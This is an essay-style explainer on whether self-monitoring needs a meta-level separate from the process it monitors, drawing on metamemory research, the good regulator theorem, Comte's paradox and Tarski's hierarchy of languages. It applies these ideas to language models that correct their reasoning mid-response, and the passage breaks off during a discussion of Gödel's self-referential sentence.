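# Does self-monitoring require a meta-level distinct from the process it monitors?

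## What do "object level" and "meta-level" mean, and why ask about transformers?

Self-monitoring is a system's capacity to track how its own work is going and adjust that work based on what it finds. Psychologists call this metacognition when they study it in people. One of their most influential accounts concerns memory, including how people judge whether they have learned something, whether they could recall it later, and whether an answer that has just come to mind is right. It describes self-monitoring as an exchange between an object level, which does cognitive work such as recalling a word or solving a problem, and a meta-level, which receives information about that work and adjusts it.

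Language models are a new and awkward case for the account. Many now write out long stretches of working before they answer, and sometimes they make a wrong step, write something like "wait, that is wrong", and redo the step. A single neural network, with a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed), produces the wrong step, the objection and the correction, although the text reads as if one party were working and another checking. It is not obvious that such a system has two levels, or that it needs two to monitor itself.

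The best-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its model of the same name.

The researchers first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using an automatic check that rewarded answers to problems when they were correct and in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the model's responses grew longer during training and that it began to reconsider what it had already written, often after "wait" or "alternatively". *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reprints a passage from the middle of training in which the model interrupts itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

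The word "wait" does carry some information about errors. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested this on OLMo-3, whose developers released its successive training stages. They took the correct opening steps of a solution, made a second copy with one arithmetic mistake, let the model continue both, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote it after 47.1% of the faulty openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Signal detection theory separates how well a signal distinguishes two cases from how readily it occurs. The first quantity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so "wait" distinguished faulty openings from correct ones better after training. The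 criterion, which is lower when a signal occurs more readily, fell from 0.46 to 0.01, so the model also wrote "wait" more readily.

This does not show a meta-level. The researchers planted the mistakes, so the model was reacting to a fault in a text rather than a slip in its own calculation, much as a proofreader does with a stranger's manuscript. A model can also evidently pick up the word "wait" by imitation, without an "aha moment". OLMo-3 wrote it at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) in its first stage of training, and about four times per thousand after a middle stage whose data included written-out reasoning. Models can also get much better at mathematics without the word. Among 18 models that lacked it before reinforcement learning, 17 still hardly used it afterwards, although accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage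 points across the 18. Counting occurrences of "wait" therefore cannot show whether anything in the network is monitoring anything else, and answering that question requires an account of what monitoring is.

### The two levels in human memory

In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) built such an account on three principles that earlier writers had used separately. They took their vocabulary from logic, where David Hilbert had used the term "metamathematics" and Rudolf Carnap the term "metalanguage", meaning a language for talking about another language.

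They start from the premise that cognitive processes split into two or more interrelated levels, though two were enough for their purposes.

They add that the meta-level contains a dynamic model of the object level, such as a mental simulation of it. In support they cite a theorem from control theory. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that under very broad conditions any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that their structures must correspond. The theorem does not cover clumsy regulators that work tolerably well, and human memory is often clumsy. It seems safer to treat the internal model as part of what Nelson and Narens mean by a meta-level than as something the theorem guarantees in every self-correcting system.

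The remaining principle defines two relations between the levels by the direction in which information flows. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta-level, and in control it flows from the meta-level to the object level. Nelson and Narens compare control to speaking into a telephone handset and monitoring to listening to it. Control changes either the state of the object-level process or the process itself, and so starts, continues or stops an action. Because control gives the meta-level no information about the object level, a system with control also needs monitoring. Monitoring updates the meta-level's model of the situation, even if the only update is that time has passed and nothing has changed.

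The comparison fits less well in one respect, because two people on the telephone are equals and the two levels are not. Only the meta-level has a model of the other level, which is why it is called "meta".

### A student before an exam

Nelson and Narens give the example of a college student preparing for an exam. Before she opens the book, she decides how well she needs to know each item for the exam, then sets her standard somewhat higher to allow for forgetting. They call this standard her norm of study. She judges which items will be hard to learn and plans her hours accordingly.

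Once she starts studying, she tries to learn an item and then assesses how well she knows it. If she can recall it now, she makes a judgment of learning, a prediction that she will still recall it on the test. If she cannot, she may still have a feeling of knowing, a sense that the item is in memory and that she would recognise it. She compares the assessment with her norm of study. If it falls short, she gives the item more time, perhaps tries another method, and assesses it again. When it reaches the norm, she stops and moves on. The reading, memorising and recalling belong to the object level. The assessments are monitoring, and the decisions to continue, change method or stop are control.

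The same exchange continues during the exam, on a shorter timescale. A quick feeling of knowing, which can come before any answer, determines whether she starts to search her memory. If she finds nothing, she keeps searching for as long as the feeling stays strong enough and the effort seems worthwhile. If she finds an answer, she writes it down only if her confidence in it passes some threshold. That threshold can shift without any change in what she remembers. Nelson and Narens cite findings that marijuana makes people give more wrong answers in recall tests but doesn't affect the probability of correct recall.

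None of this requires the monitoring to be accurate. Nelson and Leonesio told people to study each item, with no time limit, until they were sure they would recall it. The participants then recalled 49% of the items. One possible reason is that people judging their memory straight after study can rely on a copy of the item still in short-term memory, which is a poor guide to whether they will remember it next week.

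Koriat and Helstrup (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, describe a similar failure. Learners predicted the same level of recall whether they expected the test immediately, a day later or a week later, but their actual recall dropped considerably over the week. When the experimenters asked other people to estimate how much learners would forget over those intervals, the estimates were close to correct. People appear to have a reasonably good understanding of forgetting but not to use it when they judge their own learning from how easily an item comes to mind. Koriat and Helstrup take such results as evidence that people infer these judgments from cues rather than directly reading memory strength.

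Nelson and Narens allowed for errors in self-monitoring. They compared introspection to a telescope, which an early astronomer trusted to give a true view but a specialist in optics examines to find where it distorts. They wanted to study introspection as the specialist studies the telescope. A system that monitors itself imperfectly may still use the results to change its own behaviour, and they considered introspection an important part of memory because of that use. The same allowance has to hold for machines, so a false alarm after a sound step does not by itself disqualify a language model as its own monitor.

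### What falls short of a meta-level

The figure that introduces the framework also shows three arrangements that lack something a true meta-level has.

One is a mechanism without feedback. An upper component acts on a lower one but receives no information from it, so its instructions are the same however the work is going. For example, a timetable that gives every chapter exactly twenty minutes controls a student's studying but does not change in response to it.

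Another is "spylike", meaning it has information about the system but no power over it. Nelson and Narens give the example of a time traveller who may watch history but not affect it. A 1966 memory experiment by Underwood came close to this. People's judgments of how easy items would be to learn predicted how quickly they learned them, but the experimenter set the pace, so participants could not spend extra time on the items they expected to be hard.

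In the last arrangement, the relation is symmetric. When two heads of university departments discuss their departments, each learns a lot about the other's, but neither is above the other.

These cases show that the framework is stricter than it may first appear, since a meta-level needs information, influence and a one-sided relation to what it oversees. But the framework does not restrict what the levels are made of, and Koriat and Helstrup warn that the distinction between cognitive and metacognitive processes "is not sharp". The same type of process may be cognitive on one occasion and metacognitive on another, and it is often hard to say which level a process belongs to. For example, a student may recall a definition because she needs it in a proof or because she wants to find out whether she still knows it, and the act of recall could be identical in both cases.

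### How a transformer produces text

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It handles text as tokens and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, attention brings information to each position in the text from other positions, using several components called heads that work in parallel. A smaller network then transforms each position's vector separately.

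Both operations add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. If x is the vector on its way into a layer, the attention heads h₁ to hₙ and the smaller network m change it in two steps:

x′ = x + h₁(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

For the heads, x stands for the vectors at all the positions they can read from. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the name residual stream for this running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to. If a network computed both an answer and a sign that the answer was doubtful, both could be in the same vector, and the design doesn't reserve a place for the sign of doubt.

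Attention in these models lets the computation at each position draw only on that position and earlier ones. At the end of the stack, the network turns the vector at the latest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. The program then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. A response of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes, all through the same weights. Some services save time by adding a small second network that drafts a few tokens ahead for the main one to accept or reject. This doesn't change the probabilities of the resulting text.

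A reasoning trace is text that the model writes in this way before its final answer. Each token of the trace joins the input for the next pass, just as the user's question did. Suppose a trace contains "17 × 3 = 54". The network had given "54" some probability, perhaps a high one, and the program picked it. On the next pass, the network computes over text that already contains the mistake. A few passes later, the most probable next token may be "Wait". Once "Wait" is in the text, a correction becomes a likely continuation, and the trace goes on with "17 × 3 = 51". The same network, with the same weights, ran on every pass.

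Attention at a given layer reads what earlier positions held at that same layer. The upper layers' results at one position can therefore reach the upper layers at later positions directly, but they can return to the lower layers only through the token that the program picked. The preceding tokens determine the internal vectors at earlier positions, but later positions can still read those vectors, so a sign of doubt that the model never writes down could in principle affect later text. Whether this happens in practice is a question for experiments. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in calling unwritten uncertainty "informationally inert" on the grounds that generation depends only on the preceding tokens.

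### The question

The exchange about 17 × 3 appears to have both of the flows that Nelson and Narens describe. Information about a step leads to an objection, and the objection changes what comes next. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this intrinsic self-correction, meaning that a model revises its reasoning in the middle of a response without outside feedback. The transcript doesn't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to the two levels. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on self-correction as a figure of speech, claims that no internal module fires on "wait" and that the model has no representation of changing its mind, although the words still shift the probabilities of what follows. That shift follows from how the model generates text, but only measurements of the network's interior can settle whether the words have an inner counterpart.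 Kou and colleagues cite work that gives some reason for caution about the essay's denial, in which turning points in reasoning traces occurred where probes (simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's internal activity) registered a shift in the model's belief.

Each arrangement that falls short of a meta-level could occur in a transformer. A model might write "wait" wherever such text usually contains it, whether or not anything has gone wrong, which would be a mechanism without feedback. The OLMo-3 results count against the pure form of this, because "wait" was nearly three times as frequent after an error as after a sound step. A network would be a spy if it carried an internal sign that a step is wrong while the text continued unaffected.

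The symmetric case is harder to dismiss. The same weights produced "54" and "Wait", and the passes that redo the multiplication have the objection as input, just as the pass that wrote "Wait" had the mistake as input. If the weights contain a model of checking, that model is also present during the multiplication. In Nelson and Narens's scheme, the object level has no model of the meta-level, and it is difficult to say which pass here lacks one.

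People present a similar difficulty. A student learns and checks her learning with the same brain, and Koriat and Helstrup found it hard to draw a line between the two. So the fact that one network does both jobs can't settle whether the levels are distinct without an argument about what makes them distinct.

Suppose a single transformer writes a faulty step, and later passes through the same weights produce an objection and a repair. Does the system contain a process that receives information about the work, has a model of it and can change it? For the system to count as monitoring itself, must that process be distinct from the work in its parts, signal, state or role?

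## How separate must the two levels be?

Nelson and Narens wrote little about what the levels consist of. In the caption to their main figure, they call the meta-level and the object level "two structures", which suggests two pieces of machinery. But the same figure includes the two heads of department, who are separate people and still do not form a meta-level and an object level, so having separate parts is not enough. Nothing else in the chapter makes separate parts necessary. Its opening principle splits cognitive processes into levels, and two processes can run in the same place.

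Nelson and Narens's account of studying supports the same conclusion. They follow the psychologists Ericsson and Simon in placing monitoring in short-term memory. To judge something in long-term memory, a person first copies it into short-term memory and inspects the copy. New items also pass through short-term memory on their way to long-term memory, so learning and judging share a store. It is also not obvious that a single process makes all the judgments. Predictions of how hard an item will be, judgments of learning and feelings of knowing do not correlate highly with one another, and Nelson and Narens concluded that any structure underlying them probably has several dimensions.

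Nelson and Narens call monitoring and control "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent". The two are defined as separate flows but can occur together. When a student covers the page and tries to recall a definition, for example, she finds out whether she knows it and also gets practice. The phrase describes monitoring and control, not the two levels, so it has no bearing on how far apart the levels are.

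The framework does require the levels to be asymmetric, in that only the meta-level has a model of the other. This condition is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as the object level. A student memorising a list may know that she will test herself in ten minutes, and may choose vivid images with the test in mind. If the object level is the student while she memorises, it has a model of the meta-level and the condition fails. If the levels are processes within her, the condition holds, because the process that ties a word to an image doesn't use information about the test, although the planning that chose the image does. Similarly, a network's weights may contain some model of checking, but the condition fails only if the computation that does the multiplication uses that model.

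### Meta to one process, object to another

Koriat (2019), in *Confidence judgments*, notes that Nelson and Narens expanded the framework from two levels to many in 1994, and that the critical feature of the expanded version is dominance, meaning that monitoring always obtains information about processes at a lower level. Narens, Graf and Nelson (1996) worked with a chain of three levels, where the middle level is the meta-level of the one below it and the object level of the one above.

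Suppose an exam asks for the capital of Australia. At the lowest level, a student retrieves "Sydney". She feels fairly confident in that answer. Then she remembers how often she has been sure of a capital and wrong, and decides that her confidence is too high. This judgment is about her confidence and only indirectly about the answer. Each higher level then controls the one below. Her distrust raises the confidence she requires before writing anything, and because her confidence in "Sydney" now falls short, she searches her memory again.

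"Meta" is a relative term, like "parent". A woman is a parent in relation to her daughter and a child in relation to her mother. Likewise, nobody can tell whether a process is a meta-level by examining that process alone. In a transformer, a quantity computed in the middle layers could track an earlier step of a calculation and could also prompt a later pass to output "wait". The question of whether the network has a meta-level is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which process the meta-level is supposed to oversee.

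The relation still has a direction, since nobody is her own mother's mother. The framework allows further levels but does not require them, so it does not by itself lead to an endless series of monitors.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

The asymmetry depends on one level having a model of the other, and therefore on what counts as a model. Nelson and Narens drew support from Conant and Ashby's theorem, which has a proof short enough to check. If the theorem showed that every successful controller contains an inner simulation of what it controls, then any system that controlled its own thinking would have to contain a simulation of that thinking.

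Conant and Ashby start with a set S of events in the system, a set R of actions by the regulator and a set Z of outcomes. Each pair of action and event fixes an outcome, z = ψ(r, s). They measure success by how little the outcomes vary, using the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as it can be.

Now suppose that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Moving a little probability from the rarer outcome to the commoner one would make the distribution more uneven, and that always lowers the entropy. But the entropy was already at its minimum, so the supposition is false. In any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator takes must lead to the same outcome. If there are several such actions, one can keep any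 of them and drop the others at no cost. What remains is a regulator with exactly one action for each state, which is a function

h: S → R.

This function is the whole "model". Take a heater that has to keep a room at 20 degrees on cold, mild and warm days. Its function sets it to high on cold days, low on mild days and off on warm days. The function contains no forecast of the weather and no account of how heat leaves the room. A heater with two equivalent low settings, one of which is chosen at random each mild day, would keep the room just as steady, but its setting would not be a function of the kind of day. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators are optimal without being models, and describe them as "unnecessarily complex".

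So the word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is too strong on their own terms. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also point this out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. After listing many possible meanings of "isomorphism", Conant and Ashby admit that one might seem able to make almost any assertion true, including their title, "simply by adjusting the definitions", but they thought their own case natural enough to be worth stating.

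Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is more critical. He observes that a regulator that merely copied the system's state to its output would count as a model of the system. The proof also gives the regulator direct access to the state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Letting the regulator see only an input that determines the state fixes this, but the result still shows only that the regulator acts as if it had first worked out the state and then chosen its action, which may not be what happens inside it. Similarly, a student who always stops studying at the right moment behaves as if she were consulting a running estimate of her own learning, but she may only be following a rule such as "stop after two correct recalls in a row".

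Thobani (2024) makes a philosophical version of this complaint in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. He argues that the definition of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem gives no evidence that such models are necessary. He says a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those representations to guide its actions. The heater's list makes no predictions, but a judgment of learning predicts later recall, and the student acts on that prediction.

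The permissive sense of "model" is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues against inferring machine consciousness from the theorem, accepts that regulation needs an internal model and counts a thermostat as containing one. If a model can be that simple, a meta-level needs nothing more than what a thermostat has.

Another, simpler reason theorems of this kind cannot show that the levels must be separate is that they assume it. Conant and Ashby begin with a regulator and a system as two sets of events. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a more recent reformulation, begins with two Turing machines (idealised computers) that exchange symbols over tapes. Neither setup can be used to test whether one process could fill both roles.

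### Two repairs

Wentworth then describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives information in two parts. It has to keep something from the first, and the second determines which problem it faces. He assumes that it makes optimal decisions and stores as little as it can. He also assumes that the possible problems are varied enough that, whenever two versions of the first part would justify different beliefs about the system, at least one problem calls for different actions.

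Under these assumptions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to P(S | X), the probability of each state of the system given the first instalment X. If two instalments give the same probabilities, the regulator should act the same way after either one in every later problem, so storing them differently would waste memory. If they give different probabilities, the regulator will need to tell them apart in some later problem, so it must store them differently.

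A student who finishes revising on Sunday may not know whether Monday's exam will let her choose her questions or will deduct marks for wrong answers. To do well in either case, she has to keep some sense of how well she knows each topic. She would not need to keep that information if every exam called for the same behaviour.

This gives a reason to expect some systems to model their own knowledge, but the conditions are hard to meet. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) sets the 1970 theorem aside as not immediately useful for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Wentworth's premises fit a transformer loosely at best. A transformer's decisions are not optimal, and because later positions can look back at earlier ones, it doesn't have to compress its information about a step into the smallest possible summary. Even where his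 conditions hold, they specify what the regulator must store but not which component must store it.

Virgo and colleagues take a different route and ask when an observer can interpret a system as having a model. In their setting an agent and an environment each have internal states, and at every step the agent acts, receives a sensor reading and updates its state. The observer chooses a set G of good combinations (x, y) of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set K of combinations that the pair never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then define

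ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ K },

the environment states that are compatible with the agent's being in state x, and treat this as what the agent believes. Virgo and colleagues prove that these "beliefs" always change as they should in the light of what the agent does and senses. They need no further assumptions, so in this sense every good regulator has a model.

To apply the construction to the student, we can treat her decision to continue or stop as the agent and her memory of one item as the environment. The only bad combination is that she has stopped and the item is unlearned. If she stops only after the item is learned, and it stays learned, then ψ(stopped) contains only "learned", while ψ(continuing) contains both "learned" and "unlearned". An observer can then say that she is undecided about whether she knows the item while she studies, and believes that she knows it once she stops.

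But a fixed timetable of twenty minutes per item would also pass if no item ever takes longer than that to learn. It never stops too early, so by the same definition it believes the item is learned when the time is up. The timetable uses no feedback, so a system can have a model in this sense without monitoring anything.

Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the models are trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief an observer assigns to it can never change. They contrast it with a detective, whose state changes with each clue and whose next move depends on that state. They distinguish the two by how closely each is intertwined with its environment, and leave a fuller account of this for later work.

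In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, so we cannot use the theorem to find a boundary between levels inside a network. Its definition of regulation is also nearly symmetric. Apart from a modelling choice about the order of events within a step, agent and environment could change places, and an observer could then credit the environment with beliefs about the agent. Virgo and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sides to the observer's stance, whereas Nelson and Narens place it in the system. To defend this asymmetry, Nelson and Narens need a stricter notion of a model, such as Thobani's, in which one side makes predictions about the other and uses them.

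### Four meanings of "distinct"

If the theorem doesn't determine how separate the levels must be, "distinct" needs its own definition. It can mean separate parts, a separate signal, a separate state or a separate role, and even adding up a restaurant bill can involve some of these without the others.

The two levels can be read as separate parts, with one component doing the work and another monitoring it. A separate monitor can still miss an error if it relies on the same faulty information as the component it checks. For example, Ann copies the prices from a menu and adds them, and Ben checks her total. If Ann wrote a 1 where the menu has a 7 and Ben works from her copy, he will get the same wrong total and approve it.

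A signal is separate when the evaluation draws on information at least partly independent of what produced the answer. Ann can get such a signal without Ben. She goes back to the menu, rounds each price, and finds that the rough total is far from hers. Nelson and Narens report a similar case from memory research, where preliminary experiments by Dunlosky and Nelson indicated that judgments of learning predict later recall better after a short delay, when people rely less on the copy in short-term memory. The same person makes the immediate and delayed judgments, but from different evidence. Independence is a matter of degree and depends on the kind of error. If Ann adds up her copied column a second time, she may catch a slip in the carrying, but she cannot catch the misread price.

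A separate state is a monitoring state distinct from the state it monitors. Ann slows down at 8 + 7. A waiter could infer that she is unsure, but the slowness may just be a feature of the adding. If she also feels doubtful about the line, or puts a question mark beside it, the doubt or the mark is about the sum but not part of it. How rich this second state must be is disputed. Proust (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Metacognition*, describes a "monist" camp, for whom uncertainty counts as metacognitive only if the subject explicitly judges herself to be uncertain, and a "dualist" camp, for whom a feeling of uncertainty can be enough.

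In Koriat's theory, confidence is a separate state from the answer, but it isn't based on a separate signal. He proposes that a person facing a question with two possible answers samples a few cues from memory, picks the answer that most of them support, and bases her confidence on how consistently the same cues support it. So if the cues consistently support the wrong answer, she will be confident in it.

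To test this, Koriat reanalysed 108 items, ranging from general knowledge to the lengths of lines. The majority answer was right for half of them and wrong for the other half. Across 120 participants, the average rank correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.05, compared with 0.25 between confidence and agreement with the majority. This difference is hard to see in ordinary tests because the majority is right on most of their questions. The result fits a monitor that shares its evidence with the process it monitors, but it does not prove that the evidence is exactly the same.

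Last, a separate role means that the same machinery does the work at one time and the monitoring at another. Ann adds the column and then checks it, using the same arithmetic both times. Proust traces the feedback view of metacognition to Miller, Galanter and Pribram, who in 1960 described behaviour as a cycle of testing and operating. The system compares the current state with the goal, acts to reduce any difference, tests again, and moves on when no difference is left. This cycle specifies the order of the jobs, but not whether different machinery performs them. A fuel gauge, by contrast, is a separate part that monitors the tank all the time and never does the work of moving the car.

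Each reading leads to a different expectation about a single network:

- If the parts are separate, disabling certain heads or layers should spoil the checking and leave the calculation intact, and disabling others should do the opposite. Having one set of weights does not exclude this, because a network contains many components.
- If there is a separate signal, something inside the network should distinguish right answers from wrong ones even among answers to which the network gave the same probability.
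- If there is a separate state, researchers should be able to change an internal sign of doubt and thereby change the model's readiness to object, while the step in question stays as it was. Finding such a sign with a probe would not be enough, since the probe might be reading the representation of the answer itself.
- If only the role is separate, the same components should serve both jobs, and the difference should come from the text in front of them. A network that had no chance to go over its work would then be unable to check it.

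More than one of these could hold of the same network, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the others.

### What the framework requires

Of the four kinds of separation, Nelson and Narens's framework requires a separate state. They define monitoring by its effect on the meta-level's model of the situation, and a model that can be wrong about a process cannot be that process. For example, when people felt sure of items that they then failed to recall, their model did not match their memory. The framework also requires that the model influence the process and that the process have no model of the meta-level.

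"Distinct" can mean having separate parts or separate roles, but neither is sufficient for self-monitoring. Heads of department are separate people, yet they don't form a meta-level. A person who alternates between two jobs has separate roles, but monitors nothing unless one job involves receiving information about the other. Using the same weights therefore does not rule out self-monitoring in a network that works on one pass and checks on a later one, provided that the later pass forms some state about the earlier step and that this state affects what follows.

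Nelson and Narens require information to flow from the object level to the meta-level, but they set no condition on how independent it must be of the process that produced the answer. Ben, with Ann's copied prices in front of him, still counts as a monitor under their definition, even though he will miss the misread price every time.

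## Can one process be both observer and observed?

Nelson and Narens need the monitoring state to differ from the state it monitors. A much older argument goes further and concludes that nobody can observe her own thinking as it happens. The French philosopher Auguste Comte put it forward in lectures that he began to publish in 1830. A mind can observe anything except itself, he wrote, because a thinker cannot divide in two, with one half reasoning and the other watching. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, in *Introspection and Metacognition*, a set of lecture notes, quotes the passage and calls it Comte's paradox. In steps, it says:

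1. Observation needs an observer and an object, and the two must be distinct at the time.
2. When a thinker tries to observe her thinking as it happens, the organ that observes is the organ that thinks.
3. That organ cannot split into a part that thinks and a part that observes.
4. So she cannot observe her thinking as it happens.

Comte inferred that introspection was worthless as a method for psychology. John Stuart Mill answered in 1865 that we can examine a thought through memory just after it occurs. His answer removes Comte's reason for giving up on introspection. Mill believed that it also refuted the argument, but it is compatible with all four steps, which exclude only simultaneous observation.

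The delay Mill describes is usually harmless for monitoring. A student who tries and fails to recall a definition, then notices a moment later that she failed, still has the information she needs. Her failure and her noticing are successive states of one mind.

The delay does lose some detail. The computer scientist Don Perlis (2008), in *There's no me in meta*, quotes William James, who divided the stream of thought into resting places and the flights between them. James wrote that stopping a flight to look at it destroys it, like catching a snow crystal in a warm hand, and that once the flight has ended, the conclusion overshadows whatever led to it. In Dehaene's example, most people who add 13 and 28 can say whether they began with the tens or the units, but not how they turned 3 and 8 into 11.

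Memory also varies in reliability. Dehaene cites a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which only 11 of 34,408 answers conflicted with what participants said they were doing. He also cites Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain the choice while holding the photograph. In a fifth of the trials, the experimenters had secretly swapped the photographs. Participants missed 74% of the swaps and justified choices they had never made, in as much detail and with as much confidence as usual. Dehaene follows Ericsson and Simon in thinking that verbal reports are reliable when they directly describe what is still in short-term memory, but the reasons for a preference may never have been there.

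### Parts of a brain

Dehaene answers Comte by denying the third step. Mental processes rely on many partly specialised processors, so some of them might observe others. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is well placed to do so because it can receive information from all the rest. Dehaene claims only that nobody can rule this out.

An artificial example shows the idea is at least coherent. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali built a neural network that learned to classify images, and a second network that received the first one's internal states and learned to predict its errors. For part of the training, the first network got better at classifying images while the second got worse at predicting the first one's errors.

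This reply accepts Comte's first step but identifies two organs where he assumed one. It therefore explains how a system with separate parts could monitor itself, but not whether a system without them could. Dehaene also thinks Comte raised two questions that remain open: whether asking people to introspect changes the processing they are supposed to report, and whether perfect and complete introspection can be proved impossible.

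Philosophers in a neo-Aristotelian tradition, such as Peter Hacker, reject both Dehaene's answer and Comte's question. In their view, only a whole person or animal can observe, not a region of its brain. If the prefrontal cortex literally watched the sensory areas, it would be a small person inside the head, and we could ask Comte's question again about that person. Firing in one region may indicate what caused it, as smoke indicates fire, but it does not represent its cause the way a painting represents its subject.

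These critics also deny that introspection is a kind of observation, since we have no inner eye and there is nothing for it to see. A child first learns to talk about roses, and later learns to answer "How do you know?" with "I saw one". When she reflects on whether she is angry or in love, she uses concepts she acquired with language, along with imagination and judgment.

The critics apply this to blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex sometimes respond to moving objects while insisting that they see nothing. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, who coined the term, proposed that the damage disconnects visual processing from a monitoring system elsewhere in the brain. The critics point out that an older pathway through the midbrain can explain the responses. These patients meet some of our ordinary criteria for seeing and fail others, so neither "they see" nor "they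 don't see" fits. The critics see no need for an inner monitor to explain why.

The criticism is serious against the claim that awareness consists of one part of the brain looking at another. It is much weaker against monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense. A smoke alarm can respond to smoke and turn on the sprinklers without depicting the fire, and one brain region could respond to trouble in another in a similar way. Nelson and Narens do require more than a response, because their meta-level must have a model of the process it monitors. But their main examples are judgments by whole people, and a student can predict that she will recall a definition tomorrow without having an inner observer.

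Her prediction can also turn out wrong. Some neo-Aristotelians hold that introspection leaves no room for mistakes because it isn't observation. That may be true of "I am in pain", but it is false of "I know this well enough for the exam", which is the kind of judgment that matters for monitoring.

### Nelson's appeal to Tarski

Nelson took up Comte's paradox in his 1996 article "Consciousness and Metacognition". In *Tudatosság és metakogníció viszonya*, a Hungarian survey of how consciousness and metacognition are related, Csíkos (2006) reports that Nelson found psychology's existing answers unsatisfactory and borrowed one from the logician Alfred Tarski.

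Tarski was dealing with the Liar, a sentence that declares itself untrue. Call it λ, so that

λ ↔ not True("λ").

Any adequate notion of truth should also satisfy the rule that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says:

True("λ") ↔ λ.

Together, the two lines imply that λ is true if and only if it is not true. The contradiction requires a language that can refer to its own sentences and has a word for their truth.

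Tarski's solution was to replace the single language with a series, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. L₁ might contain sentences about snow and numbers. L₂ contains sentences about the sentences of L₁ and has a word for "true in L₁", and L₃ does the same for L₂. Because expressions at each level refer only to things at a level already defined, no sentence can refer to itself, and nobody can construct λ.

The same restriction resolves a paradox related to the Liar, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-reference. A predicate is "heterological" if it isn't true of itself. "German" is heterological because it isn't a German word, while "deutsch" is a German word and so isn't heterological. But if we ask whether "heterological" is itself heterological, either answer implies the other. In Tarski's series, the word applies only to predicates from lower levels, so the question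 can't arise.

Nelson applied this to the mind. Just as L₂ is about L₁, which is about the world, a meta-level could be about an object level that deals with the world. The thinker would not have to be observer and observed at once, because the meta-level would observe the object level.

The mind may not need this remedy, because self-monitoring does not by itself produce a contradiction as the Liar does. It does so only if we assume that the monitoring is both complete and always correct. Suppose that Ann, adding up her restaurant bill, marks every line she writes as right or wrong, and that one of the lines is "I will mark this line wrong." If she marks it wrong, the line is true and her mark is mistaken. If she marks it right, the line is false and her mark is mistaken again. She must either leave the line unmarked or make an error. Dehaene seems to have had this kind of proof in mind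 when he suggested that perfect introspection may be impossible. The proof does not rule out self-monitoring in people whose confidence is often wrong.

Handing the marking to someone else would not help either. If Ann writes "Ben will mark this line wrong" and gives the bill to Ben, he is in the same position she was in. Csíkos, following the philosopher Mark Sainsbury, makes the general point that two sentences that refer to each other can create a paradox like the Liar, even if neither refers to itself. Csíkos takes this as a reason to doubt Nelson's use of Tarski, but Tarski's levels exclude circles as well as direct self-reference, because each level can refer only to levels below it. Ben would avoid the problem if nothing on Ann's bill could mention his marks.

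Tarski's hierarchy supports the asymmetry between the levels in Nelson and Narens's framework, but it doesn't show that the levels must be different people, organs or parts. Consistency doesn't require even the asymmetry. Saul Kripke's 1975 theory, which Perlis cites, allows a language to contain a word for "true" that applies to its own sentences, by leaving sentences such as the Liar without a truth value.

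### Self-reference without paradox

Perlis calls monitoring "hierarchical" when the observer is separate from what it observes, and "loopy" when the two can overlap or be identical. He thinks Tarski's ban on self-reference is too broad. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is both meaningful and true, but it doesn't fit at any level of Tarski's hierarchy.

Speakers of natural languages break the ban all the time. People ask in English how to spell an English word or what an English sentence means, which takes only a few extra terms, such as "word" and "sentence." English therefore serves as its own metalanguage. A speaker can even describe the sentence she is saying.

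Mathematics provides a more exact case. Kurt Gödel gave every formula of a formal system a number, so that statements about formulas became statements about numbers. If the system can express enough arithmetic, it can then express facts about its own proofs. In particular, there is a formula Theorem(x) that holds of a formula's number when the system can prove that formula. A result called the diagonal lemma then supplies a sentence g for which the system can prove

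g ↔ not Theorem("g").

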